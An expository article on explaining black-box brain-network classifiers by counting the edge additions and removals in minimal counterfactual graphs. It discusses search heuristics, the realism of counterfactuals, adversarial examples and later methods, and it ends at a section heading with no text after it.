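# Global explanations of graph classifiers from aggregated counterfactual edge changes

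## Graph classifiers, brain networks and counterfactual graphs

A graph consists of nodes and edges that link pairs of nodes. A graph classifier takes a whole graph and returns a class label. For example, it might take a map of which regions of a person's brain are active together and return 1 for "patient" or 0 for "control". Many graph classifiers are black boxes, meaning that a user can submit a graph and get a label but cannot inspect how the classifier produced it.

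*Counterfactual Graphs for Explainable Classification of Brain Networks* (Abrate and Bonchi, 2021) proposed a way to find which connections such a classifier responds to across a whole dataset of, say, a few hundred brain graphs, using only queries to the classifier. For each graph in the dataset, the method searches for a second graph that gets the opposite label and differs from the first in as few edges as possible. It records which edges were added or removed, then counts how often each edge appears among the changes.

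Their motive was that neuroscientists already have plenty of tools for diagnosing mental disorders, so they have limited interest in a classifier that only predicts well. They would rather know which connections it uses to tell the two groups apart, because those connections might be worth studying.

### Graphs that share their nodes

The method needs every graph in the dataset to have the same set of nodes, V. Graphs can then differ only in their edges, so each graph can be described by its edge set E. With n nodes there are n(n − 1)/2 possible edges, and each is either present or absent.

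The classifier is a function f that assigns 0 or 1 to every possible graph over V. Abrate and Bonchi treat it as an oracle that returns only a label for any graph they query. Their follow-up with Giulia Preti, *Counterfactual Explanations for Graph Classification Through the Lenses of Density* (2023), explicitly assumes that f is a trained model with unknown internals, that one can query it at will, and that it does not change between queries. The method depends on the last assumption because if the same graph could get a 0 today and a 1 tomorrow, we could not attribute a flipped label to an edge change.

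Sharing a set V is only useful if each node denotes the same thing in every graph of the dataset, a property called node identity. If node 37 is the left hippocampus in one person's graph, it is the left hippocampus in everyone's. The edge between nodes 37 and 80 then refers to the same pair of regions in every graph, so it makes sense to count how often that edge changed across the dataset. Abrate and colleagues also mention networks of gene co-expression, protein interaction and gene regulation, where a node stands for the same gene or protein throughout.

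Molecules are the standard counterexample. A molecule is a graph of atoms joined by bonds, but the numbering of the atoms is arbitrary. Leaving out hydrogens, caffeine has fourteen atoms and ethanol has three, so ethanol has no atom 4 or atom 9 to match caffeine's. Even when two molecules are the same size, sharing a number doesn't make atom 4 of one the counterpart of atom 4 of the other. A tally of changes to "the bond between atoms 4 and 9" would therefore depend on how the atoms were numbered.

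Many methods for learning from graphs suit molecular graphs. Bahi (2026) explains in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that each node in a graph neural network carries a list of numbers, which the network repeatedly updates by combining it with a summary of the neighbours' lists. The summary does not depend on the order of the neighbours, and the update rule is the same at every node, so one trained model works on graphs of any size and shape. This is an advantage when the graphs have no nodes in common. When they do, Lanciano, Bonchi and Gionis (2020), in *Explainable Classification of Brain Networks via Contrast Subgraphs*, call discarding the correspondence between nodes a "fatal loss of information".

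### From a brain scan to a graph

The brain graphs come from functional magnetic resonance imaging. When neurons in part of the brain become active, blood flow there increases and oxygen-rich blood displaces oxygen-poor blood, and the scanner detects this change. Scanning a person at rest produces a signal over time for each of a great many small volumes of brain tissue. Researchers then use an atlas, which divides the brain into standard regions, to merge those signals into one time series per region.

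Node identity comes from the atlas. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Tewari, Le and colleagues, 2025), a review of work on dementia, notes that consistent regions allow comparison across people. It also lists several atlases that define the regions differently. The widely used Automated Anatomical Labeling atlas has 90 regions, or 116 with the cerebellum; the Desikan-Killiany atlas divides the cortex into 68; the Schaefer atlas comes in versions with 100 to 1,000. Node identity therefore holds within a dataset that uses one atlas, but an edge count made with one atlas does not carry over to another.

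Lanciano and colleagues give the fullest account of the remaining steps. Each person in their data has 116 time series of 145 measurements. For regions i and j with series x_i and x_j, they compute the Pearson correlation

r_ij = Cov(x_i, x_j) / (σ(x_i) σ(x_j)),

which runs from −1 (the two signals always move in opposite directions) to 1 (they move in step). Doing this for every pair gives a 116 × 116 table with 6,670 distinct entries. They then choose a threshold t and draw an edge between i and j exactly when r_ij is greater than t. Their threshold is the 80th percentile of the correlations. Abrate and Bonchi set it at the 90th. If one takes the percentile within a single scan, the first choice leaves about 1,334 edges per person and the second about 667.

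An edge in the resulting graph represents functional connectivity, a statistical association between the activity of two regions over time, and not a nerve fibre. Structural brain graphs, which researchers usually derive from the diffusion of water along white matter, are meant to represent physical connections, and they may not match the functional graphs.

A missing edge is harder to interpret, because the two regions' activity may be either unrelated or strongly opposed. The threshold is also relative, so a pair of regions can lose its edge when other pairs become more correlated, even if its own correlation has not changed.

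### Two datasets and four classifiers

Abrate and Bonchi used two datasets. The autism dataset has 49 patients and 52 typically developing controls, with 116 regions per graph. Lanciano and colleagues had selected these children, all aged nine or under, from the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange, a public collection with scans of 1,112 people. They limited the selection because age, sex and even whether the eyes are open during the scan affect the signal, and a classifier could pick up on those differences instead of the diagnosis. The second dataset, on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), has 190 patients and 330 controls, with 190 regions per graph.

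The autism data have 6,670 possible edges per graph but only 101 children, and the ADHD data have 17,955 possible edges per graph but only 520 people. With so many more edges than people, quite different rules can separate the two groups about equally well, so it is unclear which rule a given classifier has learned.

The four classifiers in the 2021 experiments all convert a graph into a list of numbers and pass the list to a conventional classification algorithm, but they differ in how they get the numbers.

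Contrast Subgraphs, the method of Lanciano and colleagues, looks for a set of regions with many edges among them in one group and few in the other. Let w_A(u, v) be the fraction of people in group A who have an edge between regions u and v, and w_B(u, v) the same for group B. The method searches for the set S that maximises

δ(S) = Σ (w_A(u, v) − w_B(u, v) − α),

where the sum runs over all pairs of regions in S and α is a positive number that penalises large sets. Running the search in both directions produces two sets, one denser in patients and one denser in controls. In the simpler of the two versions that Lanciano and colleagues tested, a person's graph boils down to two numbers, the count of edges inside each set. One rule that they read off the autism data is that a child with more than 62 edges among a particular 15 regions (out of a possible 105) probably belongs to the autism group.

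*graph2vec* (Narayanan, Chandramohan and colleagues, 2017) adapts models of text by treating a graph as a document and the neighbourhoods around its nodes as the words. It trains a neural network so that graphs with similar neighbourhoods get similar lists of numbers. Every node needs a label, and where the data provide none, the method uses the node's number of edges. These labels don't identify the nodes, so two brains with the same pattern of connections in entirely different places would contain the same words.

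*Sub2Vec*, by Adhikari, Zhang and colleagues, also adapts a text model, but its sentences are random walks, which start at a random node and repeatedly step to a random neighbour. Abrate and Bonchi used the variant that records the identity of each node along the walk. Neither they nor Lanciano and colleagues count Sub2Vec among the classifiers that take account of node identity. That seems too harsh for this variant, since its walks are sequences of region names.

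The fourth classifier, Autoencoders, comes from *Unsupervised Network Embedding for Graph Visualization, Clustering and Classification* (Gutiérrez Gómez and Delvenne, 2019). An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input into a short list of numbers and to reconstruct the input from that list. Here the input is the graph's adjacency matrix (the table of which pairs of nodes have an edge), or a power of it, after a few edges are randomly added or removed. The network is trained to recover the original version. Each pair of regions has a fixed position in the input, so the method relies on node identity from the start.

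Counting edge changes requires node identity in the data, though the classifier doesn't have to use it. One can query a Graph2Vec classifier with brain graphs and tally the changes by region just as well as with the other three. But if the classifier responds to a pattern of connections wherever in the brain it occurs, the tally will only show where that pattern occurred in these particular graphs.

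### Counterfactual graphs

Take a graph G with edge set E. A counterfactual graph for G is a graph G′ over the same nodes that gets the other label, f(G′) = 1 − f(G), while staying as close to G as possible. Closeness here means edit distance, the number of edges that one must add or remove to turn one graph into the other:

d(G, G′) = |E \ E′| + |E′ \ E|.

The first term counts the edges in G that are missing from G′, and the second counts the edges in G′ that are missing from G. Their sum is the size of the symmetric difference of the two edge sets. For example, let G have nodes a, b, c and d and edges ab, bc and cd, and let G′ have edges ab, cd and ad. Getting from G to G′ takes one removal (bc) and one addition (ad), so the distance is 2.

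Edit distance counts every edge equally. Removing an edge whose correlation barely exceeded the threshold adds 1 to the distance, and so does removing an edge between two regions whose activity is almost perfectly correlated, even though the first removal corresponds to a much smaller change in the scan.

The two terms also support different explanations. If removing an edge helped to flip the label, its presence mattered to the original classification, and if adding one helped, its absence mattered. Some methods, such as CF-GNNExplainer, which Abrate and colleagues discuss as related work, search for counterfactuals only by removing edges, so they can't attribute a label to a missing edge. That would be a serious omission for autism. Lanciano and colleagues cite earlier findings of unusually strong connectivity between the striatum and the limbic cortex in autistic children, but also of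 connections between the cerebellum and parts of the cortex that are characteristic of typically developing children. A classifier that has learned the second kind of difference will respond to missing edges.

Abrate and Bonchi illustrate the idea with a patient from the autism dataset, USM_0050453, whom a classifier built on Contrast Subgraphs puts in the autism class. Removing one particular edge and adding another flips the label to typically developing. This changes 2 of 6,670 pairs of regions and is easy to put into words. If the first two regions had not been connected and the second two had been, the classifier would have returned the other label.

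The sentence is about both changes together, so it leaves open whether either alone would have been enough and whether other pairs would work equally well. For a classifier that only counts edges inside two sets of regions, there would normally be many such pairs, because removing any edge inside the first set lowers the first count by one and adding any edge inside the second raises the second count by one. The particular edges in the explanation therefore depend partly on which ones the search tried.

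An account like this, of a single prediction, is a local explanation. Abrate and colleagues give another, in which they group the edge changes into larger areas of the brain. A patient in the autism class would have been assigned to the other class with less activation in the frontal lobe and more co-activation between several other areas. ("Activation" is loose here, since the classifier's input contains only links between regions.) A global explanation describes how the classifier behaves over a whole dataset. One patient's two edges may be peculiar to that patient, but an edge that recurs in the counterfactuals of dozens of people is much better evidence that the classifier depends on it. The edge counts are meant to reveal such patterns.

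Aggregating counterfactual edge changes across a dataset requires a counterfactual for every graph in it, and checking all the candidates is rarely feasible. A graph with 116 nodes has 6,670 neighbours at distance 1, about 22 million at distance 2 and about 49 billion at distance 3, and ruling out each one takes a query to the classifier.

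## Finding the nearest counterfactual, and whether it is a realistic graph

Since nobody can check every candidate, the search has to be selective. For a graph with edge set E, the problem that *Counterfactual Graphs for Explainable Classification of Brain Networks* sets is to find

E* = arg min d(E, E′), over all graphs E′ with f(E′) = 1 − f(E).

There are 2^(n(n−1)/2) graphs on n nodes. For the 116 regions of the autism data, that is 2^6,670, a number with just over 2,000 digits. An algorithm with access only to labels can't rule out a closer counterfactual among the graphs it hasn't queried, because a black box could assign its labels in any pattern. Abrate and Bonchi therefore use a heuristic with two phases, each capped at 2,000 queries.

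### Away from the graph and back again

The first phase edits the original graph until the classifier changes its label. At each step the algorithm makes k edits (k is 5 in the experiments) and then queries the classifier once. For each edit it flips a fair coin to choose between adding and removing an edge, and then picks an edge at random from those available. A brain graph in these data has roughly 667 edges and 6,000 unconnected pairs of regions, so without the coin flip, picking uniformly among all pairs would add an edge nine times out of ten. The algorithm keeps a list of the edges it has changed so that it never changes one back. The phase fails if the queries run out before the label changes.

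Many of those random edits probably had nothing to do with the flip, so the second phase tries to undo them. It picks k random pairs of regions on which the current counterfactual differs from E, restores them to their original state and queries the classifier. If the label is still flipped, the restored graph becomes the current counterfactual and k goes up by one. If the label reverts, the algorithm discards the attempt and lowers k by one. Suppose the first phase stopped 300 edits away and k starts at 5. Twenty successful queries in a row, undoing 5 edits, then 6, then 7 and so on, would remove 290 of them. Near the boundary k falls to 1, and the algorithm tries the remaining edits one at a time. If it can't undo an edit, it removes that edit from the pool of candidates until the next success. The phase ends when the pool is empty.

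Under these rules, if the pool empties before the queries run out, the algorithm has tried undoing each remaining edit on its own since the last success, and every attempt brought back the original label. So no single edit in the final counterfactual is superfluous. But it may not be the nearest counterfactual. Undoing two edits together might still keep the changed label, and the second phase can only choose among edits that the first phase made, so the search will miss the nearest counterfactual if it requires changing any other edge.

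Abrate and Bonchi call this version oblivious, because it uses only the graph and the classifier. Their data-driven version also uses a labelled dataset to decide which edges to pick. For each edge e, let D⁺(e) be the number of graphs in the dataset that contain e and whose true label equals f(E), and let D⁻(e) be the number that contain e and have the opposite label. The edge's weight is

w(e) = D⁺(e) − D⁻(e) if e is in E,

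w(e) = D⁻(e) − D⁺(e) if e is not in E,

and the algorithm picks edges with probability proportional to max(ε, w(e)), where ε is a tiny positive number. Say an edge occurs in 30 of the 49 autistic children and 12 of the 52 controls. If the classifier puts a graph in the autism class and the graph has this edge, removing it gets a weight of 18. If the graph lacks the edge, adding it would only make the graph more typical of its present class, so the weight is −18 and the algorithm will almost never pick it.

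Two details of this scheme look questionable. First, the weights compare raw counts, so unequal group sizes distort them. In the ADHD data, with 190 patients and 330 controls, an edge that occurs in 30% of each group carries no information about the diagnosis. Yet it occurs in 57 patients and 99 controls, which gives it a weight of 42 for addition to a graph in the patient class. Second, the second phase uses the same formula to choose which edits to undo, so it first tries to undo the edits most typical of the difference between the classes. If the aim is to keep informative edits, it would make more sense to try those last. Such choices can affect which edges are counted later.

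As a baseline, Abrate and Bonchi search the dataset for the nearest real, unedited graph that has the opposite diagnosis and that the classifier also puts in the opposite class.

### How far away the counterfactuals are

The results for the oblivious search are averages of five runs on each graph in the autism data. The table gives the spread across graphs.

| Classifier | Edits, 10th percentile | Edits, median | Edits, 90th percentile | Queries, median |
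|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast Subgraphs | 2 | 9 | 19.8 | 157.4 |
| Sub2Vec | 4 | 134 | 476 | 299.5 |
| Graph2Vec | 1.5 | 33.5 | 207.4 | 181.6 |
| Autoencoders | 1.6 | 3.8 | 9.2 | 141 |

The nearest suitable real graph was about 1,000 edits away on average. In the ADHD data, where graphs have more regions, Contrast Subgraphs used a median of 43.8 edits and 406 queries. The nearest real graph there was about 2,250 edits away.

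The median search takes a few hundred queries at most, whereas checking just the graphs at distance 1 would take 6,670 in the autism data. With Contrast Subgraphs, the data-driven version found its first counterfactual within 400 edits for 80% of the graphs, much closer than the oblivious version's first counterfactual. After the second phase, the two versions ended up at similar distances, though the data-driven one needed fewer queries. Abrate and Bonchi take this as evidence that both get very close to the best possible counterfactual. It is some evidence, but both versions share a limitation, since they can only undo edits they have already made.

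They also argue that a smaller edit distance makes a better explanation, and suggest using edit distance alongside accuracy to choose between classifiers. Autoencoders does best by far on that standard, but if changing four of 6,670 pairs flips the label, the classifier may be fragile. The large distances are ambiguous too. Sub2Vec's median of 134 could mean that its boundary is far from most graphs, or that the search gets stuck on the way back.

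### A classifier with a known optimum

To see how close the search gets, Abrate and Bonchi built a classifier for which they could calculate the answer. The two edge counts from Contrast Subgraphs place each graph in a plane, with the count for the set denser in controls as x and the count for the set denser in autistic children as y. A linear support vector machine, which looks for the straight line that best separates two groups of points, then supplies a boundary y = mx + c. It classifies 78% of the training graphs correctly. For a graph at (x₀, y₀), they take the optimal counterfactual to be the foot of the perpendicular to the line:

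x_c = (x₀ + m·y₀ − m·c) / (m² + 1), y_c = m·x_c + c.

On average, the counterfactuals that the search found were 1.83 edits from this point.

The perpendicular minimises straight-line distance, but not necessarily the number of edits. If the two sets have no edge in common, each useful edit moves the point one unit horizontally or vertically, so moving along a single axis crosses the line in the fewest edits. For example, if the line has slope 1/2 and the graph is 10 units directly above it, the perpendicular route goes 8 units down and 4 across, which takes 12 edits, while going straight down takes 10. At worst, the perpendicular route takes about 21% more edits than necessary.

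The counts are also whole numbers, while the coordinates of the foot of the perpendicular usually aren't, so some of the gap of 1.83 is unavoidable. The gap is between two end points, so it doesn't translate directly into wasted edits. The result is still encouraging for a classifier this simple. It is weak evidence about Sub2Vec or Graph2Vec, where one edit can alter many of the walks or neighbourhoods that the classifier uses.

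### Close to a real brain, but could it be one?

If each autism graph has about 667 edges, two graphs that are 1,000 edits apart share only about 167 of them. Two random graphs of that size would share about 67. The brain graphs in this dataset therefore differ greatly from each other, yet a handful of edits is typically enough to change a child's predicted class under two of the classifiers.

A counterfactual that is close to the original graph is not necessarily realistic, although Abrate and Bonchi say that closeness "guarantees that the produced counterfactual is a realistic example". A counterfactual is valid if the classifier gives it the other label, which the search checks with a query. It is minimal if no closer graph has the other label, which the search aims for. It is plausible if some brain, scanned and processed in the same way, could have produced it, but the search doesn't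 test for this.

A single edit can be enough to make a graph implausible. Suppose regions i, j and k have correlations r_ij and r_jk both equal to 0.9. Then r_ik must be at least 0.62. If the threshold is 0.5, all three pairs have edges, and the edge between i and k could disappear only if at least one of the other two correlations also weakened. The search deletes the edge without enforcing this constraint. If the threshold is instead the 90th percentile of each person's correlations, every real graph has the same number of edges, so the processing could never produce a counterfactual with seven additions and two removals.

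The small distances are partly defensible for Contrast Subgraphs. That classifier ignores every edge outside its two sets of regions, and a set of 15 regions contains only 105 pairs. Most of the 1,000 edits between two children's graphs are therefore irrelevant to it, and nine edits inside such small sets might be a substantial change. Autoencoders reads the whole adjacency matrix, so this defence doesn't apply to its median of 3.8.

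Edits on that scale might also be smaller than the noise in the data. *Numerical uncertainty in analytical pipelines lead to impactful variability in brain networks* reports an experiment that introduced small numerical errors into the software that turns scans into networks, then used the networks to predict whether people had a high or low body mass index. Accuracy ranged from 0.520, about chance, to 0.716, which was better than with the unperturbed networks. The experiment involved a different prediction task and did not count edits to individual graphs. But if numerical errors can matter this much, a difference of two edges may not correspond to any difference between brains.

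### The resemblance to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives the case of a handwritten 0 that a digit recogniser reads as a 5 once a few dots appear around it. Such an example and a counterfactual explanation can both come from the same calculation, which minimises

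d(x, x′) + λ·d′(f(x′), y),

where x is the original input, x′ the altered one, y the label one wants and λ a number that balances the two terms. So it is natural to ask whether a brain graph nine edits away explains the classifier or merely fools it.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, consider counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples formally equivalent, and look for the difference in whether the altered features mean something to people, as income does and a single pixel doesn't. The edges of a brain graph do well on this test because each joins two named regions. But Freiesleben imagines a loan applicant who gets the loan by claiming to own two more pets. The number of pets is meaningful, yet the applicant has still tricked the bank. Changing an edge between the hippocampus and the cerebellum could trick a classifier in the same way.

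Freiesleben distinguishes adversarial examples, which must be misclassified, from counterfactuals, which need not be. A perfect classifier would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. This distinction seems right, but it is hard to apply to brain graphs. Anyone can see that a slightly altered picture of a 3 is still a 3, but clinicians diagnose autism from behaviour, and an edited graph has no corresponding child whose behaviour they could observe. As Freiesleben allows, an unrealistic input may have no true label. The classifiers also mislabel many of the original graphs. Three of the four have accuracies between 65% and 68% on the autism data, so flipping a predicted label will sometimes correct it.

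Even without true labels, we have reason to suspect that many of these counterfactuals are quirks. Freiesleben explains why the shared calculation tends to yield adversarial examples for images. The training data occupy a tiny part of the input space, and real examples of different classes lie far apart. A nearby input with a different label therefore probably lies where the classifier has seen no data and has to extrapolate. The autism data fit this description. They contain 101 of the 2^6,670 possible graphs, and reaching the nearest suitable graph of the other class takes about 1,000 edits.

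Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, tested how closely counterfactuals resemble adversarial examples on tabular data about income and criminal justice. For each input, they ranked the features by how much a counterfactual method changed them, did the same for an adversarial attack, and correlated the two rankings. When both methods were of the same type, the average correlations were between 0.90 and 1.00, even for methods that use a generative model to keep their results close to real data. A counterfactual can therefore be realistic and still fool the classifier.

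Classifiers of brain connectivity can be manipulated. *Gradient-based enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning* reports an attack that altered data from 1,126 people to make a classifier look better than it was. Accuracy at predicting self-reported sex from functional connectivity rose from 79.4% to 100%. The attack used information from inside the model, which Abrate and Bonchi's search doesn't have.

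### Does averaging help?

The global explanation combines counterfactuals from the whole dataset, which can cancel out quirks only if they differ between graphs. The theories of adversarial examples that Freiesleben recounts suggest different answers on whether they do. Szegedy and colleagues placed adversarial examples in improbable regions of the input space. If each brain graph has its own such regions nearby, the edges involved will vary from person to person and none will build up a large count. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to many classifiers being close to linear. Ilyas and colleagues argued that classifiers pick up features that do predict the label in the data but are fragile and mean nothing to people. On these last two accounts, a quirk belongs to the classifier as a whole, and many graphs will share it.

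The linear case is simple enough to work out. Let the classifier's score be w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature, and let s be the score at which the label flips. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that, with suitable settings, the counterfactual method they study changes x by

δ = ((s − w·x − b) / ‖w‖²)·w.

Only the fraction in front depends on x, so all the inputs on one side of the boundary move in the same direction, and those on the other side move in the opposite direction. Averaging the changes within a predicted class therefore gives a multiple of w, however many inputs we include. If chance differences among 101 children have given an edge a large weight, that edge will be just as prominent in the average as in any single counterfactual.

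Edges can only be added or removed whole, and edit distance would favour the available edges with the largest weights, but the changes for every graph would still be selected from the same ranking of edges by weight. This applies, for example, to the classifier with the known optimum, because its score is a weighted count of edges.

Averaging can remove the effects of chance in the random search and quirks peculiar to one person. Quirks shared across people survive, but I would not call that a defect in a description of the classifier, because they are part of how it behaves. To find out whether the shared quirks reflect anything beyond this sample, one would have to train classifiers on separate groups of children and see whether the same edges recur. Abrate and Bonchi computed their counterfactuals for the graphs in the training set.

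### Explainers that add edges

Later work has mostly concerned graph neural networks, and many of the early methods could only delete edges. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) extends one of those methods, CF-GNNExplainer, to also add edges and change node features. The extended method, XPlore, treats every entry of the adjacency matrix as an adjustable number, uses the classifier's gradients (how its output responds to tiny changes in the input) to decide which entries to change, and rounds the result to 0 or 1. Because it needs the gradients, it wouldn't work on a black-box classifier that returns only labels.

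On 17 of 18 datasets, XPlore had the highest or joint highest validity, which is the share of graphs for which a method finds a counterfactual. On a dataset that contrasts trees with graphs containing cycles, XPlore succeeded on every graph. CF-GNNExplainer, which only deletes edges and so can never create a cycle, succeeded on 50%. When De Sanctis and colleagues mapped the graphs by similarity, counterfactuals from two rival methods were among the trees despite having the label "cycle", while XPlore's counterfactual was among the graphs with cycles. XPlore generally makes more edits than its rivals, which suggests that the closest counterfactual is not always the most convincing one. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that XPlore still partly exploits the classifier's mistakes on unfamiliar inputs.

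*A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) compares several recent methods with a crude baseline that tries combinations of up to two deletions and two additions. Some of the datasets contain artificial graphs whose correct label depends on a small attached shape, such as a five-node cycle or a "house". The baseline flipped the label of every artificial graph, with an average of 1 to 1.27 edits. On three real datasets of molecules and sentences, it succeeded on only 44% to 65% of the graphs, partly because it ran out of time. GCFExplainer, which looks for counterfactuals that serve many graphs at once, succeeded on all of these real graphs but needed about 17 or 18 edits. CF², which only deletes edges, succeeded on 1% to 22%.

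The artificial graphs also let us test whether an edit is related to the correct rule. Villia and colleagues measured the share of edits that touch the attached shape. On the simplest dataset, the baseline used one edit per graph and scored 0.6, so in about 40% of cases a single change outside the shape flipped the label. A few of these edits may be consistent with the correct rule, since an added edge can create a new cycle elsewhere, but it is hard to believe that they all are.

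Villia and colleagues describe the baseline's scores as low and use them to argue that validity and small size aren't enough. I think their conclusion is right but "low" is misleading, because the baseline came first, joint first or second on three of the four artificial datasets. Two of the more sophisticated methods, RSGG-CE and GIST, scored between 0.26 and 0.32 throughout, so sophistication evidently doesn't keep a method focused on the correct rule.

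### Generators built for brain networks

Two recent methods try to make the counterfactual look like a real brain network. *CFBrainAug* (Qiao and Li, 2026) starts with the network of a real person who has the opposite diagnosis, was scanned at the same site, and has a network similar to the original. A neural network then refines this starting network under three penalties. The first encourages the network to divide into eight modules, groups of regions with dense connections inside and few between. It pushes the eight smallest eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from its connections, towards zero, because the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate pieces in the graph. The second penalty keeps the eigenvalues close to those of the original network, and the third keeps the connections close to those of the starting network.

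Qiao and Li add the resulting networks to the training data. On data from 184 people at the New York University site, this gave an accuracy of 74.1%, compared with 66.3% without added networks and 68.1% with networks from an adapted version of Abrate and Bonchi's search. Dropping the modularity penalty reduced Qiao and Li's accuracy to 66.8%, so the penalty seems to help with diagnosis.

The networks are less convincing as explanations. The classifier gave only 66.9% of them the opposite label, because the penalties don't depend on its output, and only 60.0% had the intended number of modules. The link to the original person is also a problem, because eigenvalues stay the same when the names of the regions are shuffled and so can't determine which regions are connected. The individual connections come from somebody else, so when Qiao and Li subtract the original network from the counterfactual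 and treat the largest differences as candidate biomarkers, these are likely to include ordinary differences between two people.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-Atlas-Guided Generative Counterfactual Attention for Explainable Cognitive Decline Diagnosis Using Multimodal Connectomes*, study older people with normal cognition, subjective cognitive decline or mild cognitive impairment. Their generator takes a person's table of correlations and the target group's average table, and produces a version of the person's table that should belong to the target group. It processes the table in blocks that correspond to six functional networks in the brain atlas, to preserve their organisation. A second network is trained to distinguish generated tables from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic output. A separate classifier then uses the difference between the generated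 and original tables to weight the connections.

In a hospital sample of 77 people with normal cognition and 75 with subjective decline, these weights raised accuracy from 80.0% to 93.3%, and on a public dataset they raised it from 66.7% to 72.8%. The generated tables varied in realism. Their correlation with reference tables averaged 0.436 and ranged from 0.186 to 0.876, depending on the groups and the direction of the change. Shen and colleagues caution that such figures measure the quality of the generated tables and don't prove biological causality. The average table is also a strong hint about the answer, so the differences may largely reproduce the contrast between group averages.

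Both methods gain some plausibility by addressing a different question from the one Abrate and Bonchi asked. They use counterfactuals to improve a diagnosis, and neither searches for the smallest change that flips the label of a classifier someone else has trained. An unconstrained search can reveal that such a classifier responds to an implausible combination of edges, which a generator that avoids those combinations would hide. The unconstrained search is therefore better for auditing a classifier, but it is a poor way to show what a patient's brain would look like if healthy.

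## Counting edge changes over both classes

In *Counterfactual Graphs for Explainable Classification of Brain Networks*, Abrate and Bonchi pool the edge changes from all these searches over the whole dataset. They keep four counters for each possible edge, counting additions and removals separately for graphs that the classifier puts in class 0 and those it puts in class 1.

### Four counters per edge

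Let P be the set of pairs (G, G′) that the searches produce, where G has edge set E and its counterfactual G′ has edge set E′. For any edge e,

C₀⁺(e) = the number of pairs in P with f(G) = 0 and e in E′ but not in E,

C₀⁻(e) = the number of pairs in P with f(G) = 0 and e in E but not in E′,

C₁⁺(e) = the number of pairs in P with f(G) = 1 and e in E′ but not in E,

C₁⁻(e) = the number of pairs in P with f(G) = 1 and e in E but not in E′.

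C₀⁺(e) is how often the search added e when changing a class-0 graph to class 1, and C₀⁻(e) is how often it removed e. C₁⁺(e) and C₁⁻(e) are the same counts for changing class-1 graphs to class 0. A high C₁⁻(e) suggests that the presence of e helps keep graphs in class 1, and a high C₁⁺(e) suggests that the absence of e helps keep them there.

Class 1 means autism here. The predicted class of patient USM_0050453 flips when one edge is removed and another is added. Together, the patient's graph and its counterfactual add 1 to the removed edge's count in C₁⁻ and 1 to the added edge's count in C₁⁺. The counts for the other 6,668 possible edges don't change.

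The subscript refers to the predicted class, regardless of diagnosis, so an autistic child misclassified as a control counts towards C₀⁺ and C₀⁻. This is the right choice for describing the classifier. However, three of the four classifiers are correct for only about two thirds of the children, so the children counted under class 1 are only partly the same as the autistic children.

Each edit adds 1 to exactly one of the four counters, so the counters summed over all edges equal the total edit distance between the graphs and their counterfactuals. A graph far from the decision boundary therefore contributes more to the totals than one close to it. With Sub2Vec, a graph at the 90th percentile of distance (476 edits) contributes 119 times as much as one at the 10th percentile (4 edits).

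According to Tewari and colleagues, global explanations of brain-network models often consist of importance scores averaged over a cohort or counts of how often a method selects each feature. The edge counters are also frequencies, but they preserve the direction of each change and the class it started from.

### A rule that needs two edges out of three

In a small example of what the counters capture, the graphs have nodes A, B, C and D, and the classifier returns 1 if a graph has at least two of the edges AB, AC and BC. The other possible edges, AD, BD and CD, don't affect the output. The dataset has four graphs, each small enough that we can list all its nearest counterfactuals.

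| Graph | Class | Nearest counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| {AB, AC} | 1 | remove AB, or remove AC |
| {AB, AC, BC} | 1 | remove any two of AB, AC and BC |
| {AB} | 0 | add AC, or add BC |
| {CD} | 0 | add any two of AB, AC and BC |

That makes ten pairs of graphs. One of the first graph's two counterfactuals removes AB, and so do two of the second graph's three, so C₁⁻(AB) = 3. We find the other counts the same way.

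| Edge | C₀⁺ | C₀⁻ | C₁⁺ | C₁⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| AC | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| BC | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AD, BD, CD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counters identify the right edges. CD scores zero, even though one of the inputs contains it, because reaching a nearest counterfactual never requires changing it. The counters also show the correct direction of change, with all three relevant edges added to class-0 graphs and removed from class-1 graphs.

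But the table doesn't show that the classifier requires at least two of the three edges. Suppose it had required at least one, or all three, with the same four graphs as inputs.

| Rule | C₀⁺ for AB, AC, BC | C₁⁻ for AB, AC, BC |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| At least two | 2, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 2 |
| All three | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |

Under every rule, the same edges score above zero in the same two counters. The numbers differ, and with only four inputs one could infer the rule from them, but in other cases this is impossible. Suppose there are four edges p, q, r and s. One classifier returns 1 if a graph has both p and q, or both r and s. Another returns 1 if it has both p and r, or both q and s. Suppose each classifier is given one graph with none of these edges and one with all four, and every nearest counterfactual is used. Both classifiers then produce C₀⁺ = 1 and C₁⁻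 = 2 for each of the four edges, and zero in the other counters. But they return different outputs for a graph that has only p and q. The rules differ in how they pair the edges, and the counters lose that information because they treat each edge separately.

The unequal counts in the original example are also easy to misread. The rule treats AB, AC and BC identically, but C₁⁻ is 3 for AB and 2 for BC because both class-1 inputs contain AB and only one contains BC, so there were fewer chances to remove BC. A ranking by raw count partly reflects which graphs happen to be in the dataset, so the counts need correcting before they are used to rank edges by importance.

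Nobody can list every nearest counterfactual for a real brain graph. If we instead take one per graph and break ties at random, BC is missing from the removals a third of the time, when the search removes AB and AC from the second graph. It is missing from the additions one time in six. The chance that it is missing from both is only 1 in 18, so an edge that is missing by chance from one class's changes will usually appear in the other's.

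### Why both classes are necessary

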